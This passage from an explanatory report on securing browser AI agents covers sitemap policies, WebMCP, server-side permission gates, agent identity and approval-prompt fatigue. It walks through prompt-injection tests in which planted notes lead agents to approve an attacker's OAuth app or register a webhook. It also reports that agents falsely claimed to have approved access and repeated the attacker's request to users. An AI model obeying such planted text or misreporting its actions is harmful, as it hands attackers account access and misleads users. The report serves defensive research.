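The models did worse on retail tasks that also required them to extract details such as a spending limit or a quantity. Gemini got 81 percent of these completely right, GPT-5.1 84 percent and Claude 97 percent. There were only 32 such tasks, so each one accounts for about three percentage points.

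Some mistakes are more dangerous than others. In one task, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, and a model chose a policy for the shopping cart instead. In another, the user wanted to create a list and rename it, but the model allowed only the first step. An agent with too few permissions fails at its task, which is annoying but safe. But sometimes a model chose more policies than the task required, which gives an attacker more permissions to exploit. The researchers don't report how many mistakes were of this kind.

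The tasks were also clearer than many real requests. The researchers rewrote an existing set of tasks to name the website naturally and include realistic limits. In a separate test of choosing websites, the models correctly returned an empty list for 96 to 99 percent of the tasks that named no website. But when asked to post a question on the product page of a Sony television, they often chose Sony's own website.

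The researchers tested the enforcement on two GitLab tasks from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. The tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it. WASP's prepared injections are fairly weak. When the researchers repeated the benchmark's own tests, the attacks succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent against the other models. If the researchers had used only these attacks, most would have failed because the model ignored them, and the test would have shown little about CELLMATE.

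The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker had taken full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, to carry out the harmful steps directly in the browser. The scripts tried, for example, to delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker's SSH key. CELLMATE allowed the browser only to read and write GitLab issues, and it blocked all 12 scripts.

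This is good evidence that the extension blocks forbidden requests even if the model doesn't resist the attack. But all 12 attacks needed an action that the policies didn't allow. WASP also includes attacks on a copy of Reddit, in which the agent posts phishing messages or harassment. The researchers left these out because posting a comment there is a legitimate action and only its content is harmful.

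CELLMATE slowed the browser slightly. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25 percent longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15 percent longer). The delay was less than a fifth of a second per visit, which a user would probably not notice because the agent's model usually takes much longer to choose each step.

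### What CELLMATE can't prevent

A hijacked agent can still misuse any action its task requires. In the GitLab tests, CELLMATE granted permission to read and write issues. If that permission covers every project, as the policy names suggest, the agent could read a confidential issue in the user's private project and post its contents in a public project. A policy limited to one project would prevent this, but a developer would have to provide it.

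CELLMATE also doesn't track where data comes from. If a task involves both Gmail and Amazon, and the agent may write product reviews, CELLMATE wouldn't stop it from copying an email into a review. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to designs like CaMeL, which address it with labels that follow the data.

Some actions don't have a request of their own. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the agent asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place an order. The browser may send only a chat message while Amazon places the order on its own servers, so a spending limit on the normal order request would not apply. Amazon's developers would have to list messages to Rufus as a separate action, and CELLMATE would still need to determine which messages were orders.

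Many websites also use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that the browser and server can exchange messages continuously. Shared documents often use them. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages, which are difficult to match to actions because they may be in a private format or describe only a tiny change, such as one inserted letter.

The requirement to name every website rules out some ordinary tasks. CELLMATE grants no permissions for "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop. In the parcel example, the user could name the shop but might not know which courier it used, and CELLMATE would then block the courier's site. Chrome's gating function, by contrast, can approve a new site during a task. CELLMATE also does not yet handle follow-up instructions from the user.

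The design depends above all on website owners. CELLMATE adds no protection against the misuse of actions that a sitemap leaves out. Prismata needs no help from websites. Meng and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to write sitemaps because they want to protect their users, and that volunteers could maintain lists for other sites, as they do for ad blockers. They had not yet proposed sitemaps to a standards body when they published the design.

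### Permission manifests

Other proposals also ask websites to publish information for agents, but they leave enforcement to different programs. A shop that wanted to control how agents place orders could use any of these formats:

| Format | What the shop publishes | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sitemap | The order request, with a policy that limits spending | The browser or an extension |
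| Permission manifest | A rule that the order button needs a person's confirmation | The agent's framework |
| WebMCP | An ordering tool marked as having serious consequences | The agent, or a browser that asks the user |

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* bases its format on robots.txt, a file that website owners have used since 1994 to indicate which pages automated programs may visit. Each site would place a file called `agent-permissions.json` at a standard address. Each rule in the file specifies whether agents may perform a given action on a given page element. Rules can also set conditions, such as allowing an agent to press a "Post" button at most ten times an hour.

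An agent's framework can check these rules before sending a click to the browser, but only if the framework's developer has included the check. The proposal describes the format as "non-enforceable by design" and leaves it to websites to block rule-breaking agents by other means.

The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on unsolicited direct messages. The framework gives these to the model, which may misinterpret them or fail to follow them. A hostile website could use the guidelines for prompt injection, so the proposal recommends treating them with the same suspicion as any other web content.

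Manifests mainly serve website owners, many of whom now block all automated visitors because they can't tell useful agents from harmful ones. A shop might welcome agents that follow its rules, while a news site that depends on advertising has less to gain. Manifests give users limited protection because the same rules apply to every task. If a shop's manifest allows agents to place orders, it allows this even for an agent that was only supposed to read reviews.

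The proposal's working group has written a program that reads the files and another that helps website owners create them. Major agents and websites may still not adopt the format, and there are competing formats. Jernalczyk, for example, proposes a different file that lists what agents can do on a site and how. Agent developers may hesitate to support any of these formats until one becomes common.

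### WebMCP

WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and Google, lets a web page offer agents a set of tools as an alternative to clicking. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the information it needs. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a page for booking consultations. One tool lists the available times, and another, `bookSlot`, takes a date, a time, a name and an email address. The browser passes the list of tools to the agent, the agent chooses one and supplies the details, and the page's own code makes the booking.

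The Model Context Protocol usually connects a model to a separate server. WebMCP tools instead run inside the open page and use the signed-in user's session, as Exame's *O que é WebMCP* (2026) explains. Developers therefore don't need to build a second login system for agents, but a hijacked agent can use the tools with the user's authority.

WebMCP could close much of the semantic gap. A program can allow the tool that lists available times and block `bookSlot` without having to interpret a click. But the page still has its normal buttons, so the limit would work only if the agent couldn't use those to make the same booking. CELLMATE could presumably block the booking either way, since the tool and the button would normally send a request to the same server.

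Developers can attach hints to a tool. Google's guidance for websites (2026) describes hints for tools that only read data, results that may contain untrusted content, and actions with serious consequences, such as transferring money. An agent can use the last hint to decide when to ask the user. But a dishonest site could describe a tool that spends money as one that only reads data.

The documentation for agent-browser, a tool for controlling browsers, warns that the tool's labels for untrusted WebMCP content are not a security boundary. It also advises agents not to accept a page's claim that the user has given consent.

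*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), describes two ways planted text can reach an agent through WebMCP. A hostile website can put instructions in a tool's description, or a tool can return the text in its results. In the bow tie example, a tool that fetches product reviews would return Eve's review along with the others, even if the shop were honest.

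The browser enforces some limits. By default, other websites and frames from other origins can't see a page's tools, and the page's developer has to name any origin that may use them. Tools also work only while the page is open, according to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*. These rules don't check whether the user's task requires a tool.

That check is up to the agent. In separate guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) recommends limiting an agent to origins relevant to its task and assuming that a tool changes something unless the site clearly indicates otherwise. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* similarly states that agents are expected to get the user's consent before passing sensitive information between origins. An agent whose developer ignores this advice can still use the tools.

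Meng and colleagues doubted that websites would soon offer such tools for their main functions, since most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. WebMCP has spread faster than that comparison suggests, partly because a few large companies can add it to many sites at once. According to Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP*, Shopify turned it on by default for all its shops on August 5, 2026, and Cloudflare lets website owners add it with one click. Platforms might spread agent sitemaps the same way, since shops on one platform probably share many requests.

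Fewer agents support WebMCP so far. OpenAI added it to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app in late August, according to AI Central's *The Virtuous Circle of Agentic Development*. In October, Journal du Net reported that ChatGPT and Codex were the only consumer agents with built-in support, while Claude and Gemini had none. Chrome and Edge offer WebMCP as an experiment. When Chrome's developers planned their trial, they had not heard whether Firefox or Safari would adopt it.

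The specification is also an unfinished draft from a W3C community group, not an official web standard. The draft's security section was empty when Chrome released an early preview, as Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list. An early version of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* included a function for asking the user to confirm an action, but not the steps for carrying it out.

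The group later asked other W3C experts to review the design's architecture, privacy and security. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that none of these reviews was complete on August 20, fifteen days after Shopify turned on WebMCP in its shops. One participant said security was among the biggest obstacles in the discussions, partly because people confused WebMCP with other features. The group was still working with W3C's security specialists to describe the attacks WebMCP needs to withstand.

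## Checking the agent's request at the service that receives it

CELLMATE checks requests in the browser and depends on websites to publish what those requests mean. A website's own server already has this information. When the server receives a request to approve an app or change an address, it can determine what the request would do, whichever link or button the agent clicked. But the server doesn't have the task the user gave the agent, so it can't determine whether the user wanted the action.

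### Why the service can't tell who clicked

A valid session cookie doesn't show whether a person or an agent clicked. Browsers also send a line of text called the user-agent string, which names the browser. A developer could use it to disclose that an agent is acting, but any program can put any text there. A website might detect some agents by their speed or other behavior, but a developer can change those too.

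The usual defence against cross-site request forgery is to put a random secret value in the site's own form. A hostile page can't read the value, so it can't include it in a forged request. This doesn't stop a misled agent, which is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because the agent submits the genuine form with the secret value included.

### Consent screens, scopes and webhooks

Some requests do more harm than others because their effects last. For example, a user might want a scheduling app to see their calendar through OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another. The app sends the user to the calendar provider's consent screen, which names the app and lists the permissions it requests, called scopes. One scope might let the app read events, and another might let it change them. If the user approves, the provider gives the app a token, a credential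 that works only within those scopes. The app never receives the user's password, but its access can continue long after the user closes the browser.

Criminals already exploit these consent screens through consent phishing, in which an attacker registers an app with the provider and persuades a signed-in person to approve it. The screen is genuine, so checking the web address doesn't reveal the fraud. If an agent is working in the person's session, the attacker can try to get the agent to approve the app instead.

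A webhook is a web address to which a service sends a message whenever something happens in an account. A company might register one so that its accounting software is notified of each payment. If the agent registers an attacker's address, the attacker receives the company's billing events from then on, even if the agent never runs again.

### Tests of unauthorised approvals

Hossen tested whether planted text could make an agent approve an app or register a webhook that its user had never mentioned. The agents used the browser-use framework with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They received each page as text, without screenshots, and could take up to 12 steps. Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 on a local server that hosted all the pages, with the planted text and the target on different origins.

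The consent scenario was the billing-export case described earlier. The user asked only for a summary, but a planted note led the agent to a consent screen where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to an account called Billing Workspace. In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an online guide. The planted note listed one such task, registering a webhook at an outside address. The user had delegated the setup work but hadn't chosen where the billing data would go.

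Each note was two sentences long and contained no instruction to ignore the user. The server recorded whether the approval or registration went through, so the results didn't depend on the agent's report.

Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs, 53 with the consent screen and 20 with the webhook. In another 92 runs, a harmless note replaced the planted one, and the agents never tried to approve or register anything, so they didn't make these changes on their own initiative.

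The consent screen made no difference. It showed the requested scope as a code containing the word "privileged", and the agents approved it every time. Claude Haiku also approved it in all ten runs when the screen asked the reader to check the app, the account and the code before approving.

These results are for a direct note in the main text of the page. Hossen also tested a less direct note, in small print, on an earlier version of the pages. With that note, Claude Haiku approved the request in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, in none of 10. With the more direct note on the same pages, Claude Haiku approved it in all 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in 4 of 10.

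### A written rule for the model

Hossen added a rule to Claude Haiku's prompt, but the attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. The rule stated that only the user's task could authorise an approval or access change, that page text was untrusted, and that the model should refuse unrelated approvals but still finish the summary. It also interfered slightly with legitimate work, since the agent completed only 9 of 10 approvals that the user had requested.

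Ten runs are too few to show that the rule helped. If it had no effect, a difference at least as large as 10 successes versus 7 would still arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test).

The same rule looked much better on the earlier pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages labelled the planted note as untrusted in their code and used the term "OAuth consent", which helped the model recognise that the rule applied. Real attackers don't label their text as untrusted. A company that tested its agent only on pages like these could greatly overestimate its protection.

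### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's alternative is to enforce the same rule at the service. The authority envelope is the set of exact grants that the user's task authorises, and the gate is a conventional program in the server that compares each request with it:

1. Before the agent opens any page, the server receives the envelope for the task. For a consent request, this names the app and the account. For a webhook, it gives the full web address.
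2. The agent works normally, with no change to its prompt.
3. When the agent submits an approval or registration, the server looks up what the request would grant.
4. If the grant is in the envelope, the server completes the request. Otherwise, it returns an error page.

The rule can be written as:

allow(request) only if grant(request) ∈ envelope(task)

Planted text can change the agent's request but not the envelope. The table shows how the gate treats three tasks when the consent screen is for access to Billing Workspace.

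| User's task | Envelope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the page | Empty | Rejected |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace | This app and account | Accepted |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive | This app, but a different account | Rejected |

The gate rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs. It also let the agent finish all 73 runs in which the user had asked for the action and named its details.

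| Scenario and model | Attacks completed without the gate | Attacks rejected by the gate | Authorised actions completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Consent, GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Webhook, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Webhook, GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 73 of 73 | 70 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

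The agents were just as misled with the gate as without it. They sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs and often retried after the error, making 103 requests in total, so a check that covered only the first attempt would have failed.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because a program that compares two values should give the same answer every time. The more informative results are that the agents reached the gate and that it didn't interfere with tasks that named the action.

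### When the task and the page name different accounts

In another test, the user asked the agent to approve the app Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Only the workspace was wrong, so a gate that checked just the app's name would have let the request through.

Claude Haiku submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight runs and said in its answers that it had not approved the request. A better model may catch some mistakes by itself, although GPT-5.5 still approved the unrequested app in every undefended attack run.

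### The agent's report to the user

The gate stopped the agents from granting access, but most of their answers still included the attacker's request. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate rejected, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for the user, usually in the planted note's words. In two more runs, the agent reported that it had approved the access, although the server had rejected the request.

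A user who follows this advice opens the real consent screen and clicks the button themselves. The gate is meant to restrict agents, so it would presumably allow the user's own click. The attack becomes ordinary consent phishing, except that the user's own assistant makes the recommendation. People who approve many such requests may not look closely at one more. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that developers treat the agent's summary as possibly containing the attacker's text.

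Every final answer in the webhook runs correctly reported the failure. The error page in those runs stated clearly that the server could not add the address. The error page for consent requests was vaguer, which may explain the two false reports.

### Limits of the study

A single author ran the study on a server they had built. The server required no login or extra confirmation at the approval step. Some real services require a password or code again, or an administrator's approval, before a sensitive change. These steps might stop some attacks, though an agent with access to the user's mailbox can read an emailed code, as Brave showed with Comet.

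Each combination of model, scenario and defence had only a few runs. When ten attacks out of ten succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 69 to 100 percent, since a rate of 69 percent would produce ten successes in a row about 2.5 percent of the time (0.692^10 ≈ 0.025). For the smallest group, with five successes out of five, the interval starts at 48 percent. These intervals cover only variation between runs on the same pages and don't measure how often attacks would succeed on other websites.

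A more basic limit is that the study assumes the envelope is correct. In some runs the researcher wrote it by hand, and in others a program extracted it from the task. That program recognised only two sentence forms and returned an empty envelope for everything else. Real requests are more varied, and a program that interprets them will make mistakes that might block an action the user wanted or allow one the user didn't.

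The gate also rejects vague requests. If a user asks an agent to complete the setup steps in a guide, the task doesn't name a web address, so the gate blocks even a legitimate webhook. The user then has to repeat the request with the address included. In the tests, every guide that listed an address listed the attacker's, so the results don't show how often this would inconvenience people.

The gate checked that the agent approved the scope displayed on the screen, but not that the task required it. An app chooses which scopes to request, so an app the user had named could ask for more access than the user expected. A real envelope would have to list the permitted scopes. An attacker could also look for another page or interface on the same service that allows the same action without a gate.

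Finally, the server in the tests always received the task's envelope and treated every request as the agent's. A real service also receives requests from people, who don't write down a task before they click, so applying the gate to everyone would block their ordinary approvals. The service needs a way to identify which requests come from an agent, and it needs to get the envelope from a source that web pages can't alter. A company whose employees use its own agents on its own applications could arrange both. Doing so would be harder for a bank that receives requests from dozens of companies' agents.

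The webhook check could also run in the browser, where CELLMATE runs its checks, because the request contains the whole address. But a consent approval might contain only a reference to a pending request stored on the server, so the server has to look up the details.

### Credentials limited to one task

The gate leaves the agent with the user's full session and adds a check at one point. Another approach is to give the agent a weaker credential. In the parcel example, the shop could issue a token that lets the agent read the delivery status of one order for the next hour. A hijacked agent with only this token couldn't change the delivery address or look at past orders. This token would be the kind of capability Hardy preferred.

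Ordinary OAuth scopes are usually broader than this. A scope for reading mail typically covers the whole mailbox, even if the task needs only one booking confirmation. Hossen cites research proposals from 2025 and 2026 in which a server works out narrower permissions from the user's task. Depending on the design, these permissions can specify which operations the agent may perform and on which items. In one study, tool-using agents submitted the same action with a broad credential and with a task-limited one. The model's decision was the same in both cases, so only the credential determined whether the action went through.

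These are still research designs, and they are hard to apply in the browser because a website's normal pages expect a session cookie, which usually carries all the user's rights. A shop would have to make its pages accept the narrower token or give agents a separate interface. Someone also has to translate the user's request into the right permissions, which is the same problem as writing a correct envelope.

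### Signed agent identity

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for automated programs to identify themselves in a way that others can't easily fake. It is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft by the IETF group describes a method based on digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard web address.
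2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and adds a Signature-Agent header, which helps the website find the directory.
3. The website gets the public key and checks the signature.

Any program can copy an agent's user-agent string, but it can't produce a valid signature without the agent's private key. Signing requests should be easiest for remote browsers, because the operator can keep the key on its own computers. If a company put the same key in an extension on millions of people's computers, someone would probably extract it.

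A valid signature identifies the software but not the task. A hijacked agent would sign a harmful request just as it signs a legitimate one. A service could use the signature to decide when to apply the gate, but it would still need the envelope. An unsigned request might come from an agent whose developer hasn't adopted the system, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a person clicked.

Web Bot Auth is at an early stage. The IETF working group approved the first version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) as a group draft on September 1, 2026, according to the document's history. The draft can still change substantially before it becomes a standard.

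### Standards for delegation

Delegation standards would connect the agent's identity to the user's permission. An agent might present a signed statement that the user has authorised it to approve one app for one account until midnight. The service could verify the statement and allow only the actions it covers.

There is no agreed format yet. Hossen cites a 2025 white paper on agent identity from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, and the Agent Authorization Envelope, a proposal for expressing an agent's permissions in a form that a program can evaluate. The proposal was in its third version in September 2026, but its author had submitted it to the IETF as an individual, which anyone can do.

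Even a widely accepted format would only deliver the permission to the service, which would still have to compare it with each request. In all 143 of Hossen's attack runs without the written rule, the agent submitted the details that the page had chosen. A valid statement of permission in the same message would not have prevented the attack unless the server checked those details against it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

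Websites can check agents more carefully if the agents identify themselves, but they can also turn them away. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whether a website may refuse an agent that a user has authorised. The appeals opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), identifies the core of the dispute as Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would reveal when Comet's assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant.

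Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome in its store. According to Amazon's account in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's user-agent string after Amazon blocked it.

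Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that connected to Facebook with users' permission. The appeals court held that a platform could revoke a company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that Amazon would probably win and temporarily barred Comet's agent from the store.

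On appeal, Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the agent's actions because its servers direct them. Comet sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon said this made Comet different from an ordinary browser, which only displays pages. Amazon also argued that the agent exposed customers to security risks and might choose worse prices or products.

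Perplexity replied that its servers never contact Amazon's and that the user's own browser does, as it would if the user shopped in Safari and let it fill in an address automatically. Perplexity also argued that any intention behind the agent's actions belonged to the user. Outside the court, it accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also sells agentic AI products.

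The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

### The appeals ruling

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned the ban. Smith, writing for three judges, concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and Perplexity's servers hadn't accessed Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary Comet users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

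The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's own expert, by Perplexity's account, had been unable to reproduce all the security risks, and none of the examples involved Amazon's website. The finding concerned only the evidence in that case, so it doesn't contradict Zenity's later demonstration, with ChatGPT Atlas, that a hijacked agent could order goods from Amazon.

Because the judges decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, they didn't have to decide whether a user's permission is enough when the website objects. They left open whether Perplexity might be responsible for its agent's actions under other laws, such as negligence law. They also said the result could differ if the evidence showed that Perplexity exercised more control. A remote browser might be such a case, since the company's own computers contact the website, but this is an inference from the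 court's reasoning, not part of its decision.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then returned to the lower court with an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that it relied more on contract law. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the judge indicated at a November 20 hearing that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might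 be viable.

The latest ruling came shortly afterwards and did not decide who is right. Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge had removed parts of the amended lawsuit but would let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads.

### Refusing agents through terms and technical blocks

The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit agents. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* similarly points to terms of service and technical measures as the tools platforms still have.

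Amazon used both against Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated the store's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which users enter into secure storage.

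Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker when an agent uses an account the user already has, since it may only be checking on the user's order. But Amazon's position gives developers a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a store can easily block an agent that identifies itself. If agents stay anonymous, a service that wants to protect its users with an authority envelope won't know when to apply it.

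## Asking the user for permission

A service can compare an agent's request with the user's task only if someone tells it the task. The user already knows the task, so most agentic browsers ask the user to approve at least some of the agent's actions. This protects the user only if the user reads the prompt and the prompt describes the action accurately.

### Forms of approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a lamp from an online shop and message a friend the delivery date. The table shows what the user would decide under each form of approval.

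| Form of approval | What the user decides | What the agent can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Site grant | That the agent may use the shop | Everything it does on the shop's site |
| Plan approval | Which sites it uses and its general approach | The individual steps |
| Action prompt | Whether to place this order or send this message | Everything leading up to it |
| Watching | When to step in | Every action until then |
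| Takeover | Whether to press the final button | What is in the cart and the form |

Products often combine these forms. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that developers decide explicitly which kind of oversight applies to payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages.

### Confirmations in Chrome

Chrome asks the user before its agent opens a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Because the list is fixed, text planted on a web page can't make Chrome skip the prompt, but Chrome also won't ask before the agent opens a bank's site that is missing from the list.

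Chrome also asks the user before it signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the saved passwords. This prompt presumably doesn't appear if the user is already signed in, as people usually are in their everyday browser.

Purchases and messages are harder to recognise, since no list can include every website's button for completing an order. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In Google's example, the agent adds T-shirts to a cart and stops at the payment page, where the user can take over. The user sees the real price and address on the shop's own page and doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

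While the agent works, Chrome lists each step in a log, and the user can pause the task, stop it or take control. OpenAI's Operator also let users take over the browser, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes.

### Permission modes in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- **Manual:** Claude asks before each action. The user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it.
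- **Auto:** An automated check reviews each action and blocks those it considers unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
- **Skip:** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic previously called this mode "Act without asking".

Auto is the default in the newer, Cowork-based side panel. In Manual mode, the older panel first shows a plan listing the websites Claude would use and how it would proceed. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently on those sites and asks before departing from the plan. The newer panel doesn't show a plan.

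Even on a site the user has chosen to always allow, Claude is supposed to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The authorisation rule should apply to the consent screens in Hossen's tests, provided Claude recognises them.

Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The guide doesn't specify which prohibitions conventional software enforces. The prohibition on following instructions from emails or web content must depend at least partly on a model, because conventional software can't easily determine what prompted a click.

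The guide is also inconsistent about Skip mode. It states that Claude doesn't pause to ask, but also that some actions, including permanent deletions, need explicit permission regardless of mode. A user therefore can't tell whether Claude would ask before emptying a mailbox. An August 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited permanent deletions entirely. By November, Anthropic allowed them with the user's permission.

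Anthropic has also relaxed its rules on financial sites. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner described banking sites as blocked entirely. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks before it opens financial sites, while adult sites and known sites for pirated content remain blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that its lists probably miss some sites. Employers can add their own lists, which override any permissions an employee has granted.

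### Why a reasonable-looking prompt can be dangerous

An accurate permission prompt can leave out the information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The user chose this recipient and the file name looks normal, but approving the request sends the data the user wanted to keep private.

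The risk is greater if the agent writes the permission prompt itself. An agent that has read the supplier's note might describe the file as a summary of totals, and the user would then be relying on the attacker's description when approving the request.

Showing users the technical details of an action doesn't always help them decide whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Similarly, a browser agent's request to click "Continue" might not show what the click will do.

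Site grants also cover actions the user hasn't thought of. A user might allow everything on a mail site so the agent can find a tracking number. A week later, an email with planted instructions could lead the agent to forward other messages under the same grant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

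### Evidence that people approve by habit

Researchers documented this problem long before AI agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007, 2008 and 2010 as evidence that people don't reliably notice warnings or act on them. These include one study of browsers' phishing warnings and one of Windows permission prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. But a 2013 study found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

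The largest recent study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than a browser agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To measure whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

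Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, and a browser agent that asks before every click could quickly reach 50 prompts.

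Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in the study of file problems.

An attacker might also exploit the user's fatigue by triggering many harmless prompts before the dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and is likely to approve a malicious request among them. Its results come from modelling, not from tests with people.

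### Whether better prompts help

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They recruited 80 volunteers and divided them equally among four designs. Each person reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
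| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design would show the restriction in the user's own words, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file contains raw invoice rows. It would also highlight the earlier steps that support this statement, so the reviewer can check it.

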